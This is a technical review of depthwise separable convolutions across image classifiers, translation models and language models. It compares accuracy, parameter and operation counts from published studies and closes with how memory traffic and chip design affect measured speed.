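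Tan and Le handed part of the design work to a computer. Their program searched through many possible networks for the one with the highest value of

accuracy × (operations / 400 million)^−0.07

With this small negative exponent, doubling the operations multiplies the score by 0.95, so a network with twice the operations scores higher only if its accuracy is at least 5% higher in relative terms. The result, EfficientNet-B0, consists mainly of MobileNetV2's blocks. Tan and Le added squeeze-and-excitation, a small component that strengthens or weakens each channel according to the content of the whole image. EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.1% accuracy with 390 million mult-adds.

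Tan and Le then proposed compound scaling, which enlarges such a network by increasing the number of layers, the number of channels and the image size together. Designers had usually increased only one of these. Each step multiplies the number of layers by 1.2, the number of channels by 1.1 and the image's height and width by 1.15. The number of operations is proportional to the number of layers and to the square of each of the other two quantities, so one step multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.9.

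Tan and Le tested this rule by enlarging the same small network in different ways. With only the input images enlarged, it reached 79.1% accuracy using 1.9 billion operations. EfficientNet-B1, which follows the compound rule, reached the same accuracy with 0.70 billion. Better proportions cut the number of operations by a factor of about 2.7 without any new kind of layer.

EfficientNet-B1 also matches Xception's 79.0% accuracy, but needs only a twelfth of Xception's 8.4 billion mult-adds. Both networks use depthwise convolutions, so the presence of the layer alone does not explain the difference. Tan and Le attribute their gains to a mixture of architecture, scaling and training settings, and the comparison with Xception cannot separate the effects of these factors.

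### ConvNeXt: the same swap saves much less

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, made the swap in ResNet-50, where pointwise convolutions already do about half of the work. Their aim was to find out why Transformers had overtaken convolutional networks on images. A Transformer uses attention, an operation that combines information from different positions with weights that depend on the input. Liu and colleagues changed ResNet-50 step by step until it resembled Swin, a Transformer for images, but without attention. They trained most versions three times and averaged the results:

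| Change, added to all earlier ones | ImageNet top-1 | Mult-adds (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.13% | 4.09 |
| Modern training | 78.82% | 4.09 |
| New distribution of layers, simpler first layer | 79.51% | 4.42 |
| Depthwise instead of standard 3 × 3 convolutions | 78.28% | 2.35 |
| More channels | 80.50% | 5.27 |
| Inverted blocks, similar to MobileNetV2's | 80.64% | 4.64 |
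| Depthwise step moved to the narrow part of the block | 79.92% | 4.07 |
| 7 × 7 instead of 3 × 3 depthwise filters | 80.57% | 4.15 |
| Fewer non-linear steps and other small changes | 81.97% | 4.49 |

The depthwise step reduced the mult-adds by a factor of 1.9 and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Adding channels then raised accuracy by 2.2 points and multiplied the compute by 2.2. At that rate, the network with depthwise convolutions would need about 3.7 billion mult-adds to return to 79.51% accuracy, compared with 4.42 billion before the swap. This is a saving of a factor of about 1.2 at equal accuracy, far below the factor of 6.5 estimated for MobileNet.

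In a larger network, ResNet-200, the saving disappears. The swap reduced the mult-adds from 14.38 to 7.23 billion and accuracy from 81.59% to 80.54%. Liu and colleagues then added channels, which raised accuracy to 81.85% and the mult-adds to 16.76 billion. By the same calculation, the modified network would need about 14.2 billion mult-adds to match the original accuracy, nearly as many as the original network. These estimates are rough, because they assume that accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute between the two measured sizes. But they cast doubt on the claim by Kaiser and colleagues that the swap would both shrink any convolutional model and improve its results.

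Depthwise convolutions were still useful in ConvNeXt, the finished network, because they allowed larger filters with little extra computation. Enlarging the filters from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 raised accuracy by 0.65 percentage points and mult-adds by only 2%. ConvNeXt was slightly more accurate than Swin, which reached 81.30% with 4.50 billion mult-adds.

Modern training alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.7 points, almost as much as all the later changes combined. This also affects Tan and Le's older claim that EfficientNet-B0 uses 11 times fewer mult-adds than ResNet-50, because they compared it with a ResNet-50 at 76.0% accuracy. With modern training, ResNet-50 comes close to the accuracy of EfficientNet-B1, which uses 5.8 times fewer mult-adds. This comparison is still uneven, because the newer training methods might have improved EfficientNet as well.

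### Depthwise convolutions in current efficient models

Google used computer searches to develop later MobileNets. The third version combined changes to the architecture with automated tuning for phone processors, according to *MobileNetV4* (Qin, Leichner and colleagues, 2024). Engineers still use this version. For example, *An active-learning framework for real-time depth perception from monocular vision streams* (2026) describes a system that estimates distances from a single camera's images using MobileNetV3-Small, which has about 75% fewer parameters than the standard ResNet-18 but may be slightly less accurate.

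Qin and colleagues used architecture search to choose whether and where each MobileNetV4 block has depthwise convolutions. The basic block has one pointwise convolution to expand the channels and another to reduce them. A depthwise convolution can come before the expansion, between the two pointwise convolutions, in both places or in neither. They ran one search with all four options and another restricted to MobileNetV2's arrangement. The unrestricted search found a network with 83.3% accuracy and 6.2 billion mult-adds, while the restricted search found one with 82.3% accuracy and 6.1 billion. All versions of MobileNetV4 also have some standard convolutions near the input.

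The smallest MobileNetV4 reached 73.8% accuracy with 0.2 billion mult-adds. The largest reached 83.4%, or 87% when Qin and colleagues trained it by distillation on additional data. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the extra 3.6 points came from training.

Two recent families of efficient classifiers, LowFormer and CPUBone, use fewer depthwise convolutions than MobileNetV2. Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni designed LowFormer, which combines convolutions with attention (*Beyond MACs*, 2026). In most of its blocks with up to 256 input channels, a standard convolution replaces both the first pointwise convolution and the depthwise one. Wider blocks keep the depthwise convolution. The largest LowFormer reaches 83.6% accuracy with 6.1 billion mult-adds.

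Nottebaum and colleagues restored standard convolutions in LowFormer because they ran faster on most of the hardware tested, although they require more arithmetic. When the researchers put depthwise convolutions back into all the affected blocks of LowFormer-B1, mult-adds fell from 1,410 million to 716 million and accuracy fell from 79.9% to 79.1%. That version is still more accurate than the smaller LowFormer-B0, which reaches 78.4%, and uses fewer mult-adds than B0's 944 million. By operation count, depthwise convolutions are therefore still the better choice here.

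Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni (2026) built CPUBone for ordinary processors, which can do fewer calculations at once than graphics chips. In the narrower blocks, they divide the channels of a standard convolution into two groups, which makes it an intermediate between a standard and a depthwise convolution. They also shrink its filters to 2 × 2 in later parts of the network. Only the wide blocks contain depthwise convolutions. The largest version reaches 83.1% accuracy with 4.1 billion mult-adds.

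These experiments fill in part of the spectrum that Chollet described. CPUBone-B1, with two groups, reaches 78.7% accuracy with 746 million mult-adds. Using MobileNetV2's original blocks throughout gives 78.5% with 758 million, so full separation has no advantage at this size, even by operation count. Using four groups reduces the mult-adds to 622 million and accuracy to 78.4%, while using eight reduces them to 560 million and 78.0%.

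Judged by mult-adds alone, CPUBone is no more efficient than EfficientNet was seven years earlier:

| EfficientNet (2019) | Top-1 | Mult-adds (millions) | CPUBone (2026) | Top-1 | Mult-adds (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.1% | 390 | B0 | 77.6% | 519 |
| B1 | 79.1% | 700 | B1 | 78.7% | 746 |
| B2 | 80.1% | 1,000 | B2 | 80.3% | 1,354 |
| B4 | 82.9% | 4,200 | B3 | 83.1% | 4,054 |

The two families differ in training and image size, so small differences between them mean little. Some designs from the intervening years lowered the count for small networks. GhostNetV2, for example, reaches 75.3% with 183 million mult-adds. But the table shows no halving of the count every year or two. This is partly because the goal changed. Tan and Le's search minimised operations, while Nottebaum and colleagues designed CPUBone to minimise the time a processor needs for each image.

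## Swapping the layer in translation models: ByteNet, SliceNet and what followed

*Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) introduced ByteNet, a translation model built from standard convolutions. Kaiser, Gomez and Chollet based SliceNet on ByteNet's design and tested the effect of replacing the standard convolutions with depthwise separable ones.

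### How ByteNet translates

ByteNet reads and writes single characters. It has a 30-block encoder for the English sentence and a 30-block decoder for the German one. Some earlier models encoded the whole English sentence as one fixed-size list of numbers, which made long sentences hard to translate. ByteNet's encoder instead produces a separate list for every position. To write each German character, the decoder combines the encoder's output at the same position with the German characters already written.

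German sentences tend to be longer than English ones, so Kalchbrenner and colleagues make the encoder's output 1.2 times as long as its input. A sentence of 100 characters yields 120 positions. The decoder moves along these positions until it produces an end-of-sentence symbol, and it can continue past the last one if the translation is longer. Kalchbrenner and colleagues call this dynamic unfolding.

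The decoder's convolutions are masked so that it cannot use the characters it is supposed to predict. Each filter covers only the current position and earlier ones. The whole German sentence is known during training, so the computer can process all its positions at once. A recurrent network, the usual choice for translation at the time, has to process them in order because each step depends on the state from the previous one. When translating new text, ByteNet still generates one character at a time.

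The filters are only three positions wide, so thirty ordinary layers would cover 61 characters. ByteNet extends this reach with dilation, spacing a filter's points 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 positions apart in successive blocks and then repeating the series. Kalchbrenner and colleagues report that a 30-block decoder reaches 315 characters.

Each layer does the same amount of work at every position, so doubling a sentence's length about doubles the time needed to translate it. Recurrent models with attention compared every position in the source sentence with every position in the translation, so doubling both lengths quadrupled the number of comparisons. This difference matters more when models process characters instead of words, because a sentence contains several times as many characters as words.

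Kalchbrenner and colleagues first tested the decoder alone, on Wikipedia text from the Hutter Prize, a compression contest. It reached 1.31 bits per character, better than the recurrent networks they compared it with. This is equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice among about 2.5 equally likely characters. On the WMT 2014 English-German test, a standard set of news sentences, ByteNet scored 23.75 BLEU. (The paper's introduction gives 22.85, but its tables and later papers give 23.75.) Google's recurrent system GNMT scored 22.62 with characters and 24.61 with word fragments.

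### The controlled swap

SliceNet differs from ByteNet in more than its convolutions. It processes word fragments instead of characters, and its decoder uses attention to find relevant parts of the English sentence. Kaiser and colleagues kept these features in every version they tested, so their baseline is SliceNet with standard convolutions, not ByteNet.

The saving would be smaller in the original ByteNet, which, unlike SliceNet's baseline, already has pointwise convolutions around each three-position filter. Each ByteNet block takes in and outputs 2d channels but applies the filter to only d channels, so it has about 2d² + 3d² + 2d² = 7d² parameters. The swap would reduce the middle term to about d², which would cut the total to about 5d², a reduction by a factor of 1.4.

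Kaiser and colleagues trained each version for 250,000 steps on English-German text, then measured how often its top prediction for the next token (a word or word fragment) was correct. The parameter counts exclude the tables that turn tokens into numbers.

| Separation | Filter widths | Spacing | Parameters (millions) | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 230 | 62.41% |
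| 16 groups | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 123 | 63.46% |
| Full | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 112 | 63.87% |
| Full | 3, 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 2, 4 | 113 | 64.37% |
| Full | 3, 7, 15, 15 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 113 | 64.30% |
| Full | 3, 7, 15, 31 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 113 | 64.36% |
| Super-separable, 2 and 3 groups | 3, 7, 15, 31 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 141 | 64.71% |

Full separation cut the number of parameters from 230 million to 112 million, a factor of 2.05, and raised accuracy by 1.46 points. The same swap had lowered accuracy by 1.1 points in MobileNet.

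By the operation counts, filters three positions wide should shrink by a factor of almost 3, but the total parameter count falls by less because the swap affects only part of the network. If all the replaced filters were three positions wide, they held about 177 million parameters before the swap and 59 million after it, while the other 53 million stayed the same. The grouped version fits this estimate, since with 16 groups the spatial step should add 3/16 of 59 million parameters, or 11 million, which matches the difference in the table.

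Because accuracy rose, the parameter saving at equal accuracy is larger than 2.05-fold. A bigger SliceNet with 265 million parameters reached 66.71%. Compared with the 113-million version, that is a gain of about 1.9 points per doubling of parameters. At that rate, the standard version would need roughly 390 million parameters to reach 63.87%, which would make the saving about 3.5-fold. This estimate is rough because the bigger model also had an extra, wider filter and nobody enlarged the standard version.

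Kaiser and colleagues concluded that separable convolutions are "strictly superior" in a network like ByteNet. But they give only one result per version, with no margin of error, and they stopped every version after the same number of steps. Sifre had found that an image network with separable layers needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy. If that also holds for translation, longer training might have narrowed the gap.

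A second test found no clear gain in quality. In *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions*, Felix Wu and colleagues made the swap in a newer translation model and trained each version three times. BLEU rose from 25.9 to 26.1, but each version had a standard deviation of 0.2, so the difference may be due to chance. The parameter count fell only from 208 million to 195 million. Their separable layer has a pointwise step both before and after the depthwise one, so it reduces a layer of 3d² parameters to about 2d², rather than the roughly d² that a single pointwise step would give. Translation speed hardly changed, going from 68.1 to 67.1 sentences per second.

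### Wider filters instead of dilation

In the middle rows of the SliceNet table, wider filters replace dilation. Accuracy rose by half a point at the first change and then stayed level, so a network with no dilation did as well as one with some. Kaiser and colleagues concluded that their models did not need dilation, which earlier researchers had considered essential for convolutional models of text and sound.

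The half-point gain could come from longer reach rather than from closing the gaps between a filter's points, so the comparison does not show whether wide filters are better than spread-out ones of the same reach. Four layers with filters of width 3 and spacings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 cover 31 positions, while the next three designs cover 45, 51 and 53.

The super-separable network also differs from the fully separable one in more than one way. It groups the pointwise step as well, so at equal width it would have fewer parameters. It has 141 million instead of 113 million, so Kaiser and colleagues must have given it more channels. The gain of 0.35 points came with 25% more parameters.

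### The halved cost and the record score

In their conclusion, Kaiser and colleagues state that SliceNet beats ByteNet and the previous best results "while using over two times less (non-embedding) parameters and floating point operations". The record scores and the halved cost belong to different models:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | BLEU, WMT 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with standard convolutions | 230 | not reported |
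| Same design, depthwise separable | 112 | not reported |
| Large SliceNet, depthwise separable | 265 | 25.5 |
| Large SliceNet, super-separable | 222 | 26.1 |

The model that scored 25.5 has 15% more parameters than the baseline, and the one that scored 26.1 has 3% fewer. In Kaiser and colleagues' formulas, operations per position follow the parameter count, so these models do not halve the computation either. The paper's abstract correctly separates the reduction needed to match ByteNet from the new records, which it attributes to models with "a similar parameter count".

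The large models provide better evidence for the super-separable layer than the small ones did. The super-separable network reached 67.27% accuracy, compared with 66.71% for the fully separable one, and had 16% fewer parameters. But the two networks also differ in their filter widths and number of channels.

The gap between ByteNet's 23.75 BLEU and SliceNet's 26.1 cannot measure the effect of the layer, because SliceNet also has attention and works with word fragments. GNMT gained 2.0 points when it moved from characters to word fragments, nearly as much as the 2.35-point gap. Kaiser and colleagues also tuned a length penalty, which adjusts the scores of candidate translations for their length, while Kalchbrenner and colleagues used no length correction. SliceNet scored 0.1 points above the previous record of 26.0, set by a GNMT with a mixture of experts, a design that runs only some of its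 parameters for each token.

Kaiser and colleagues nevertheless presented SliceNet as part of a trend begun by Xception and the MobileNets. They wrote that making the swap in any convolutional model gives a network that is "simultaneously cheaper to run, smaller, and performs a few percentage points better". Neither image study had shown all three gains together. Xception was more accurate than Inception V3 at about the same size but did more arithmetic, and MobileNet did much less but lost accuracy. SliceNet's small models fit the description best, with a gain of 1.5 points.

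### The Transformer appeared in the same month

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer in June 2017, the same month the SliceNet paper appeared. Kaiser and Gomez worked on both. The Transformer has no convolutions wider than one position. It mixes information between positions with self-attention, which computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each of them a list of numbers. The model compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens available to it, turns the results into weights and takes the weighted sum of those tokens' values. A feed-forward step then processes each position separately.

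This division of work resembles a depthwise separable convolution. Vaswani and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as two convolutions of width 1, which makes them pointwise convolutions. They calculate that a separable convolution needs on the order of k·n·d + n·d² operations for n tokens, d channels and filters of width k. If the filter is as wide as the sentence, k equals n, and the operation count has the same form as that of self-attention plus a pointwise feed-forward layer. Unlike attention, which computes new weights for every token, a depthwise filter applies the same weights at every position.

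Self-attention's running time grows quadratically with sequence length, whereas ByteNet was designed to run in linear time. For a typical sentence, the quadratic term adds little computation. With 50 tokens and 512 channels, n²·d is 1.3 million and n·d² is 13.1 million. Self-attention also lets any two tokens influence each other within one layer, while a signal in ByteNet may have to pass through several.

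The Transformer soon displaced convolutional translation models. Vaswani and colleagues listed these scores and amounts of training compute for English-German, to which the table adds SliceNet:

| Model | BLEU, WMT 2014 | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | 23.75 | not given |
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S (standard convolutions and attention) | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| GNMT with mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
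| SliceNet | 26.1 | not given |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base Transformer beat ConvS2S with about a third of its training compute and beat the mixture-of-experts model with about a sixth, so the compute-equivalent gains are at least 2.9-fold and 6-fold. Hernandez and Brown later reported gains of 61-fold over a 2014 model and 9-fold over GNMT on English-French. The compute figures appear to be estimates from training time rather than counts of operations, because the base model's figure equals eight graphics processors running for 12 hours at about 9.5 trillion operations per second each. No comparable figure exists for SliceNet, so its training efficiency relative to the Transformer is unknown.

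### How much of the jump came from attention

Wu and colleagues tested convolutions inside the Transformer in 2019. They replaced its self-attention but kept the feed-forward layers, the attention from the German sentence to the English one and the training method. They then improved the convolution step by step and measured BLEU on a validation set:

| Change, added to all earlier ones | BLEU |
|---|---|
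| Standard convolution, width 3 | 25.9 |
| Depthwise separable convolution, width 3 | 26.1 |
| Wider filters in later layers, up to 31 | 26.4 |
| Random removal of filter weights in training | 26.5 |
| Groups of 64 channels share one filter | 26.5 |
| Weights in each filter add up to 1 | 26.6 |
| Filter computed from the current token | 26.9 |
| *Self-attention, for comparison* | 26.9 |

The sixth row is the lightweight convolution. With 1,024 channels and a width of 7, its 16 shared filters have 112 parameters, compared with 7,168 for an ordinary depthwise convolution. The seventh row is the dynamic convolution, in which a small learned layer computes the filter for each position from the current token. A dynamic version of a standard convolution would have needed too much memory, so the method depended on the lightweight convolution's very small filters. The dynamic convolution matched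 self-attention and translated about 20% faster.

Even the plainest convolution was only one BLEU point behind self-attention, which suggests that self-attention does not explain most of the Transformer's lead over earlier convolutional models. Test scores also suggest this. The lightweight version reached 28.9 BLEU on WMT 2014 with 202 million parameters, while the best SliceNet reached 26.1 with 348 million, counted the same way. Both models use depthwise convolutions and attention between the two languages, so the additional 2.8 points must come mainly from the rest of the design, from training and perhaps from scoring, since Wu and colleagues split German compound words before computing BLEU.

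Dynamic convolutions scored 29.7 on the same test, a record at the time, but they did not replace self-attention. They did well on tasks that involved little long-range context. The language-modelling data consisted of shuffled single sentences, and the articles to be summarised were cut off after 400 tokens. In translation, Wu and colleagues also restricted self-attention to a window of at most 31 tokens without losing any BLEU. A fixed window is a disadvantage when a model has to find something thousands of tokens back.

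### Short convolutions return in language models

Depthwise convolutions came back as a small addition to other layers. Most language models are Transformers, whose attention compares each new token with all earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. State-space models such as Mamba, and related designs such as Gated DeltaNet, instead keep a memory of fixed size and update it at each token, so their running time is linear in the length of the text, like ByteNet's. These models usually pass their inputs through a depthwise convolution that covers about four tokens. Some large hybrid models, which combine such layers with attention, also include this convolution.

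This short convolution has no pointwise step of its own because the layers around it already mix the channels. A filter of width 4 over 4,096 channels has 16,384 parameters, which is negligible in a model with billions. The convolution does not replace one that needs more computation, so the operation formulas show no saving. Any gain has to come from better predictions, which allow a model to reach a given level of performance with less training.

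Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, measured the effect by removing the convolution from two of these models and adding it to a Transformer. The models had about 305 million parameters and trained on 15 billion tokens. The table gives perplexity on held-out web text, where lower is better:

| Model | No convolution | Depthwise | Dynamic |
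|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19.12 | 18.66 | 18.01 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18.93 | 18.75 | 17.95 |
| Mamba-2 | 20.26 | 19.30 | 18.72 |

Mamba-2 gained the most from the ordinary depthwise convolution. Without it, Mamba-2 was clearly worse than a plain Transformer, and adding it closed 84% of the gap. Comparisons between the usual Mamba-2 and a plain Transformer therefore include the effect of this short convolution, which only Mamba-2 has.

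The extra parameters do not explain the improvement. Sieberling and colleagues gave a plain Transformer 6 million more parameters by widening its feed-forward layers, which lowered perplexity only to 18.99. The convolution added 0.2 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 18.66. But its benefit partly overlaps with that of other improvements. In a Transformer that already normalised its queries and keys, as many recent models do, adding the convolution lowered perplexity only from 18.69 to 18.56.

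In the dynamic version, the filter depends on the current token. Sieberling and colleagues use the phrases "the old can opener" and "the old can swim" to illustrate why this might help. The first three words are the same, but the fourth determines how they are grouped. Fitting curves to models with 150 million to 2 billion parameters, they found a compute-equivalent gain of 1.33 for dynamic convolutions on the queries, keys and values. Placing them after every linear layer raised the gain to 1.60. Training also slowed by about 8% in the first case and 22 to 25% in the second, so the gain in training time is roughly 1.2 in both.

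They give no such figure for the ordinary depthwise convolution. At 2 billion parameters, it reduced log perplexity 44% as much as the dynamic convolution did, which suggests a gain of about 1.13. A slowdown of around 6% would cancel half of that gain.

The effect was bigger in larger experiments. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports 64 training runs from 2025 that tested Canon layers in models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Canon layers add short convolutions at up to four places in each block. For every token and channel, a Canon layer takes a weighted sum of the current value and the three before it, and adds the result to the current value. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), an earlier part of the same series, reports that even Canon layers with random weights helped substantially. Some image networks also worked well with random spatial filters.

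Allen-Zhu compared the models at equal accuracy. For each pair, the measurement was how early in training the version with Canon layers reached the other's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving. GLA5 in the table is Allen-Zhu's improved version of gated linear attention, one of the simplest models with a fixed-size memory. All models trained on a trillion tokens. Dividing 1 by the remaining share of tokens gives the gain:

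| Parameters | Tokens saved, Transformer | Gain | Tokens saved, GLA5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 25% | 1.3 | 62% | 2.6 |
| 3 billion | 32% | 1.5 | 40% | 1.7 |
| 8 billion | 28% | 1.4 | 24% | 1.3 |

The gain for the Transformer shows no clear change with model size, while the gain for GLA5 falls by half. GLA5 already had a short convolution in one place before Allen-Zhu added the Canon layers, so its column measures the effect of adding more short convolutions. Other models gained less. An improved Gated DeltaNet gained about half as much as GLA5, averaged over 13 benchmarks, and Mamba-2 gained little. At 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba-2's MMLU score fell from 45.4% to 43.1%.

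The gain of 1.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Transformer cannot be attributed to the convolutions alone. Allen-Zhu also restricted the Transformer's usual encoding of word positions to a quarter of the channels, because Canon layers encode some of this information. The percentages are also uncertain, since MMLU scores moved by 2 to 3 points from one checkpoint to the next and the final difference at 8 billion parameters was 1.8 points. Still, the Transformer with Canon layers had the higher benchmark average in all eight pairs trained at the same learning rate. Canon layers slowed each training step by 2.1 to 3.3% in Allen-Zhu's newer implementation, down from 12 to 14% in the first.

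This benefit did not show up in smaller experiments. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, benchmark scores mostly differed less between models than between repeated runs of the same model. Sieberling and colleagues did detect an effect in models of that size and smaller, but mainly in perplexity, which is less noisy. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, their 305-million-parameter Transformer scored slightly lower with the depthwise convolution (46.9%) than without it (47.3%).

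The experiments also show how researchers can credit a gain to the wrong component. Gated DeltaNet updates its memory by a more complex rule than gated linear attention, and its benchmark average was up to 1.1 points higher before Allen-Zhu added Canon layers. With Canon layers in both, the difference was at most 0.3 points. On these tests, much of the apparent benefit of the more complex rule may have come from mixing neighbouring tokens, which a short convolution does directly. Canon layers did not eliminate the difference in recall between Transformers and models with a fixed-size memory. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text in the input, the 8-billion-parameter Transformers recalled a stated birth year more than 97% of the time, compared with 68% for the best model with a fixed-size memory.

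Developers of large models have also begun to use short convolutions in Transformers. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Each of its 66 layers has four depthwise convolutions of width 4. Two process the keys and values, and two process the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps. The filters on the outputs have about 3 million parameters in total across the model. According to Allen-Zhu, another large open model, Marin 535B, uses similar layers. Sebastian Raschka points out that Inkling's release includes no ablation of the convolutions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contribute. Some newer designs with a fixed-size memory, including Mamba-3, have dropped the short convolution, according to Sieberling and colleagues.

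## Measured speed, energy and price

A network's operation count is the same on every machine, but users care about how much time, electricity and money a network takes. When Chollet trained Xception and Inception V3 on ImageNet using 60 graphics processors, Xception completed 28 steps per second and Inception V3 completed 31. Chollet expected that better software for depthwise convolutions would soon make Xception faster than Inception V3.

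Xception does 47% more arithmetic per image, so with batches of equal size it performed about a third more mult-adds per second than Inception V3. The processors also had to exchange parameter updates after every step, which takes about the same time for two networks of equal size and so hides part of the difference in their computing time. Xception's better use of parameters did not make training steps faster in this test, but the result does not show that depthwise convolutions ran badly.

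### Arithmetic and data movement

A processor has to load numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and then write the results back. It can move data and calculate at the same time, so a layer takes about as long as the slower of the two. Engineers call this the roofline model.

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs a layer performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. A chip's ridge point is its peak arithmetic rate divided by the rate at which it can move data. If a layer's intensity is below the ridge point, the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Sparse Convolution* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, which can perform 19.5 trillion 32-bit FLOPs and move 2 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is 9.75 FLOPs per byte.

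Lavin (2024), in *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derives the intensity of different convolutional layers. The formulas assume that each layer reads its input from main memory, writes its output there, and loads its parameters once per batch of images. They can be applied to the MobileNet layer used in the operation counts, which has 512 channels and a 14 × 14 grid, with a batch of 128 images and 32-bit numbers.

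The input and output of this layer together take 802,816 bytes per image. The parameters add 73,728 bytes per image for a standard 3 × 3 convolution and 144 for a depthwise one. The standard convolution performs 925 million FLOPs and the depthwise one 1.8 million, so their intensities are 1,055 and 2.25 FLOPs per byte. The A100 can therefore use at most 23% of its arithmetic capacity on the depthwise step. The pointwise step has an intensity of 127 FLOPs per byte, well above the ridge point.

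The same figures give the shortest possible time per image, in microseconds. The lower rows show imaginary chips with the A100's memory but faster arithmetic:

| Chip | Standard | Depthwise step | Pointwise step | Saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 32-bit | 47.4 | 0.40 | 5.27 | 8.4× |
| 10 times the arithmetic rate | 4.74 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 5.1× |
| 100 times the arithmetic rate | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.6× (slower) |

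On the A100, the saving in time is almost as large as the 8.8-fold saving in operations. On the fastest chip, the depthwise separable convolution is slower than the standard one, because its two steps each read and write the data. That chip's ridge point is near the top of the range that Qin and colleagues considered when they designed MobileNetV4. They point out that using mult-adds to predict speed means assuming a ridge point of zero, as if moving data took no time.

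The speedup also depends on batch size. When the fastest chip processes one image at a time, it has to load all 9.4 million bytes of the standard layer's parameters for each image. The depthwise separable convolution is then 3.8 times faster.

Howard and colleagues argue that a small number of mult-adds is not enough if a computer cannot perform them efficiently, so they put nearly all of MobileNet's work into pointwise convolutions. A pointwise convolution multiplies two dense matrices, one of data and one of parameters, and programmers have optimised this operation more than almost any other. For wider filters, software often has to copy and rearrange the data before it can use the same routines. Howard and colleagues write that pointwise convolutions take 95% of MobileNet's computation time, but the figure matches these convolutions' share of the mult-adds and is probably not a measured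 time.

The depthwise step can take a far larger share of a layer's running time than of its operations. *Accelerating Depthwise Separable Convolutions on Ultra-Low-Power Devices* (2024) reports an example on GAP8, a chip for very small devices, in which the depthwise step made up 12.3% of a layer's operations but 59.9% of its running time. Each depthwise operation therefore took about 11 times as long as a pointwise one.

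### Speed at equal operation counts

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ShuffleNet V2*, tested how much speed can vary when the number of mult-adds stays the same. They ran small test networks on a graphics processor, the GTX 1080 Ti, and on a phone processor, the Snapdragon 810. The table gives results for the smallest networks:

| Change at equal mult-adds | GTX 1080 Ti (batches per second) | Snapdragon 810 (images per second) |
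|---|---|---|
| Ratio of input to output channels from 1:1 to 1:12 | 1,480 → 748 | 76.2 → 57.6 |
| Pointwise convolution from one group to eight | 2,451 → 634 | 40.0 → 27.8 |
| One pointwise convolution split into four in series | 2,446 → 752 | 40.2 → 38.4 |

Data movement explains most of the first two results. A pointwise convolution with c₁ input and c₂ output channels performs c₁ × c₂ mult-adds per position, but it reads and writes c₁ + c₂ numbers. For a fixed number of mult-adds, it therefore moves the least data when c₁ and c₂ are equal. Grouping reduces the mult-adds per channel, so Ma and colleagues had to increase the number of channels from 128 to 360 to keep the total constant on the graphics processor. The network then moved almost three times as much data. Splitting a layer slows the network mainly on the graphics processor, which is fastest when it can do a lot of work in parallel.

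The penalties were smaller in larger networks. With four times as many channels, and so about 16 times the mult-adds, going from one group to eight slowed the graphics processor by a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.9.

Ma and colleagues removed the original ShuffleNet's grouped pointwise convolutions from their new version. The super-separable convolution that Kaiser and colleagues used for translation also groups the pointwise step, so its lower operation count may overstate the time it saves. MobileNetV2 has a different problem because its blocks have unequal numbers of input and output channels and apply the depthwise convolution where there are the most channels.

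The choice of measure can also change which network looks best. Dehghani and colleagues compared published image networks and found that EfficientNet was among the most accurate for a given number of parameters or operations. But on a V100 graphics processor, Swin was more accurate for a given running time. At similar operation counts, EfficientNet was slower than both Swin and RegNet, a family of convolutional networks, partly because the search that produced EfficientNet minimised operations rather than running time.

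Operation counts are a better guide to speed within a single model family. When Dehghani and colleagues increased ViT-Base's patch size from 8 to 64 pixels, operations fell 84-fold and the time per image fell 65-fold, from 7.17 to 0.11 milliseconds. However, a 48-layer ViT looked better than a wider, shallower one by operation count but had no clear advantage in speed, because its layers have to run one after another.

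Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting parameters, operations and speed together, rather than replacing operation counts with speed alone. Speed depends on the chip, the software and the programmer's skill, so a network may run slowly for reasons that have little to do with the network itself.

### Phones, graphics processors and accelerators

Nottebaum and colleagues compared networks made only of standard convolutions with networks made only of depthwise ones. The Jetson TX2 is a small computer with a graphics processor for robots and similar devices, while the Raspberry Pi 5 ran the networks on an ordinary processor. The times are in milliseconds for one image:

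| Network | Mult-adds (millions) | Jetson TX2 | Desktop graphics processor | iPhone 13 | Raspberry Pi 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard | 463 | 1.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 12.58 |
| Small, depthwise | 42 | 3.55 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 17.71 |
| Medium, standard | 956 | 2.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 24.29 |
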